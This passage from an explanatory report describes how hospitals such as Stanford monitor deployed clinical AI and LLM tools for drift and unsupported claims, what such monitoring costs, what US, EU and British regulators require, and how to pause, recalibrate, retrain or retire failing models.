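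The clearest example of a repair came from an impact review. In May 2025 Stanford launched a model that searches primary care records for patients likely to have undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the limbs. *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) describes what follows a prediction. The clinic asks the patient about symptoms, the software notifies the doctor, the doctor refers the patient to a vascular clinic, and staff there compare blood flow in the legs with that in the arms. OwnYourAI reports that some process measures missed their thresholds, and that more patients got a work-up after Stanford changed the workflow. Retraining the model would probably not have helped, because the shortfall was in the steps after the prediction.

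Another tool uses a large language model (LLM) to find inpatients who may be suited to hospice care. Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a vendor's blog post, says that Stanford adjusts or retires this tool if too many clinicians answer "Not relevant". According to OwnYourAI, the first review was favourable and led to wider use. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians agreed with the tool in 81% of their responses, and that 20% of the patients they confirmed were then referred to inpatient hospice care. If those responses are typical, about 16 of every 100 flagged patients get a referral, a low rate that a chart of agreement alone would not show.

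Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because clinicians judge only the patients the tool has flagged. As Keyes (2025) explains in the talk *Trust but verify*, clinicians also read the LLM's reasons before deciding, and a persuasive explanation may lead them to agree with a wrong recommendation. Keyes's team treats rising disagreement as a sign that documentation habits have changed or that the instructions to the LLM need adjusting.

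### How Stanford checks generative tools

An outside company can change or withdraw an LLM at any time. For a fixed task, such as the hospice screen, Stanford therefore keeps a set of patients whom clinicians have already classified and retests the tool on them whenever the LLM changes. Staff also periodically re-extract some of these patients' records and compare them with the original extracts, which can reveal a fault in the data supply.

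Stanford also has a chat tool that answers any question about a patient's record, so no fixed test set can cover its uses. Software splits a sample of the tool's summaries into single claims and looks for each claim in the record. Shah and colleagues found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary in 719 summaries from September to December 2025, compared with 2.49 in the July pilot. Complaints would not have given a reliable count, because only about 5% of users give feedback, and two thirds of it is positive.

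A similar check in August 2025 led to Stanford's clearest recommendation to retire something. GPT-4o mini, an older LLM from OpenAI, made unsupported claims much more often than the two other models in the comparison, and the team advised replacing it. Keyes doesn't suggest that GPT-4o mini had become worse. Comparing it with newer models revealed a weakness that a chart of its own past results might not have shown.

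### How many hospitals monitor their models?

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of these lacked continuous drift detection. The review reports that "the majority (47.4%)" did not evaluate accuracy after deployment, but 47.4% is not a majority, so its account of the survey needs some caution.

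Hospital monitoring can be minimal. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an executive at a major academic hospital recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had then started with a check at least once a year. Radiologists in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said that a project needs a champion with time set aside for the work. They also wanted a new check after any change in hardware or software.

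Some hospitals are building more formal systems. Vanderbilt University's *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes dashboards with a page for each model and the difficulty of supporting teams spread across a health system. The University of California, San Francisco, reports in *IMPACC Monitoring* that it started with measures that were feasible to collect and tried them first on software that drafts doctors' notes. But Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that few papers on deployed models describe ongoing monitoring.

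For commercial products, Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. That figure matches a 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues, who searched the FDA's public documents on 692 devices and found a prospective study for post-market surveillance for 9.0% of them. Such a study is more than a plan, and a company may have a plan that the public documents omit. The 9% is therefore a better measure of what companies disclose than of how many monitor their products.

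Many products also lack a good baseline for monitoring. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices, including 3 of the 1,059 in radiology. A hospital that buys a device without a registered trial may have to measure the device's normal performance locally before it can recognise a decline.

### The case for formal tests and the cost of running them

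Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests that have stated error rates, so that another analyst could repeat them and a regulator could judge them. The hospital would first use their test for changes in the data, described in the first section, and would run their test for a loss of performance only if the data had changed. If performance had fallen too far, analysts would look for the patient groups most affected, collect more outcome labels for them and recalibrate the model.

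Testing performance only after finding a change in the data could delay an alarm. With 91 inputs, as in the Toronto study, a test of the whole distribution may lack the power to detect a change that a simple count of errors would reveal. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that power can fall with many inputs. A hospital that already has outcome labels should therefore test performance whether or not it has found a change in the data. The tests Dolin and colleagues list also assume that cases within each period are independent, which isn't true if the same patients return every few weeks.

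Cost is a more serious objection. In a Scientific American article, Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, asks whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement notes that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

In the sepsis example, reviewers would have had to check the records of about 260 patients with alerts to detect a halving of precision. Shah and colleagues value a doctor's time at $120 an hour and assume that searching a record takes ten minutes, so reviewing all 260 would take 43 hours and cost about $5,200. Repeating this every quarter for 12 models would cost about $250,000 a year. A small hospital needs just as many reviews to detect the same decline, so it pays far more per patient it treats. Outcomes that the hospital records anyway, such as deaths, cost much less to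 check.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes to save money by concentrating monitoring on devices that are both unpredictable and potentially harmful. One of its methods is to test these devices periodically on existing test data. This would catch a change in the product, as Stanford's tests of LLMs do, but it can't reveal a change in patients, because an unchanged model gives the same predictions on the same data.

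### Checking one brain scan at a time

The monitors described so far need a batch of patients, but a radiologist reading a scan wants to know whether the AI is right about this patient. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), presents an *ensemble monitoring model* for programs that look for bleeding in the brain. Five separate models analyse the same scan as the commercial program. If all five agree with the program's result, the radiologist can be more confident in it, and if they disagree, the scan needs closer attention. The method requires neither outcome labels nor access to the commercial program's internal workings.

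In tests on a large set of scans, the amount of agreement helped separate reliable results from doubtful ones. A hospital could also chart agreement across all its scans. Suppose at least one of the five normally disagrees on 10% of scans, and this rises to 20%. About 81 scans would be enough to detect the rise, according to the formula used for outcomes.

The approach resembles the Detectron and D3M, which also look for disagreement between models, and it has the same weakness. If a scanner upgrade causes the same error in all six models, they will agree on the wrong answer. That agreement could do harm because, according to Stanford HAI, doctors are more likely to rely on a result that comes with clear information about its certainty. Pure concept shift is less of a concern than for the death model, since whether patients are bleeding now depends much less on later treatment than whether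 they will be alive in 30 days.

### What regulators require

Device law has traditionally focused on harm that somebody notices. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* criticises US and European surveillance for tracking malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths rather than ongoing performance. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by July 2023 had adverse-event reports and 5.8% had recalls. These low figures are hard to interpret because a gradual loss of accuracy may never produce an event that anyone thinks to report. At Penn, for example, doctors could not have reported prompts they never received.

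In the United States, the FDA's blog post *Lifecycle management approach toward delivering safe, effective AI-enabled health care* includes monitoring as a phase of a product's life. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that companies seeking authorisation describe how they plan to monitor performance, but such guidance isn't binding. A company can also ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets it make specified changes later, such as retraining the model, without a new application.

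The FDA is still working out how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating these devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable. ECRI has also begun to receive reports of AI problems through its existing network for medical devices.

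In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The Act's original text applies the high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests ways to meet Article 72 that the Act itself does not require. It recommends tracking measures that include calibration, missed cases and how often doctors override the software. It also recommends that contracts divide the work between the company and the hospital, because the company usually needs the hospital's data.

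Since June 2025, stricter rules in Great Britain have required device makers to have a post-market surveillance plan. Hospital practice is less settled. Luis and colleagues present their monitoring platform as a way for hospitals to stop relying on occasional audits and incident reports.

None of these rules sets an accuracy measure, an alarm limit or a deadline for repairing a failing model. Their only deadlines are for reporting serious incidents, generally 30 days for manufacturers in the United States and 15 days in the EU and Great Britain. Without such requirements, measures can be suited to each model, but hospitals have no standard to copy. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, quotes practitioners' repeated requests for guidance on methods.

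### Choosing a response

The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward for each model and a plan that escalates from pausing the model to recalibrating it to retiring it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* proposes choosing between such options according to the level of risk. The hospital should check the data supply before trying any of them, because the check takes little effort and the other responses can make a data fault worse.

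Engineers can compare missing inputs, software versions and the age of laboratory results with those from before the alarm. If a laboratory feed breaks, for example, the death model may fill the gaps with normal values and its predictions may be too low. If analysts correct this by raising all the predictions, the predictions will be too high once engineers repair the feed. Missing inputs can also be a problem when the feed is working. At Penn, many blood tests were missing because patients had not had them, so there was no fault to repair.

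A hospital can pause a model without knowing what caused the alarm, but someone must have the authority to do it. Health Data Management advises hospitals to settle in advance who can override a tool immediately, who can suspend it across a unit and who can decide that it is safe to use again. The harm from a pause depends on how much good the model was doing. Amusa and colleagues describe COMPOSER, a sepsis model in San Diego whose introduction coincided with 22 additional survivors over five months. If the model was responsible for all of them, pausing it for a month because of a false alarm would lead to four or five more deaths. The evidence comes from a before-and-after comparison, so the true benefit could be smaller.

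During a pause, the hospital can keep the model running without showing its predictions to doctors. This provides the same kind of information as a hold-out set.

A hospital can quickly reduce an excessive workload by raising the alert threshold, but it first needs to know why alerts increased. In the earlier example, an outbreak and a new scanner each raised the number of flagged patients from 170 to 240 per 1,000. Raising the threshold to restore the old number would remove 70 alerts. After the scanner change, most of those would be false, but during the outbreak two thirds of flagged patients have the disease. If the 70 were typical of that group, about 47 sick patients would lose their alerts, though the actual number would probably be lower because a higher threshold removes the patients with the lowest scores first. Reviewing a few dozen flagged patients would show which change caused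 the increase.

Recalibration suits a model that still ranks patients well but predicts the wrong level of risk. It needs enough outcome labels from after the change. If the true risk has risen from a predicted 10% to 13%, the correct adjustment to the calibration intercept is 0.30. The busy hospital admits 800 patients in four weeks, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.11. The small hospital admits 80 in that time, which gives a standard error of 0.33, larger than the error the adjustment is supposed to remove. The small hospital could easily make its model worse by acting so soon. Recalibration is also the wrong response if deaths have fallen because doctors acted on the predictions.

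Retraining can repair a model that no longer ranks patients correctly, but it needs the most evidence: many labelled patients from after the change, a reason to think the change will last, and a separate set of recent patients for testing. In Toronto, too much training on recent patients made the network worse. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, training on outcomes that the model itself had altered also did damage. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a trade-off in which retraining too often makes a model unstable and retraining too rarely lets it decay. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends setting the acceptance criteria before an update and keeping the old version so that the hospital can return to it.

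A hospital may have reason to retire a model that has not drifted. Amusa and colleagues describe an early-warning score at two Duke hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts in a year. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the score had no detectable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Its measured accuracy could have stayed level throughout. Finding out whether a tool helps patients may require a trial, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* proposes a procedure for deciding when a monitoring signal should lead to one.

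Before retiring a model, the hospital also has to find out who else uses its output. Several offices of the Veterans Health Administration use the same risk score to select patients and measure quality of care, so withdrawing it without a replacement would disrupt all of them.
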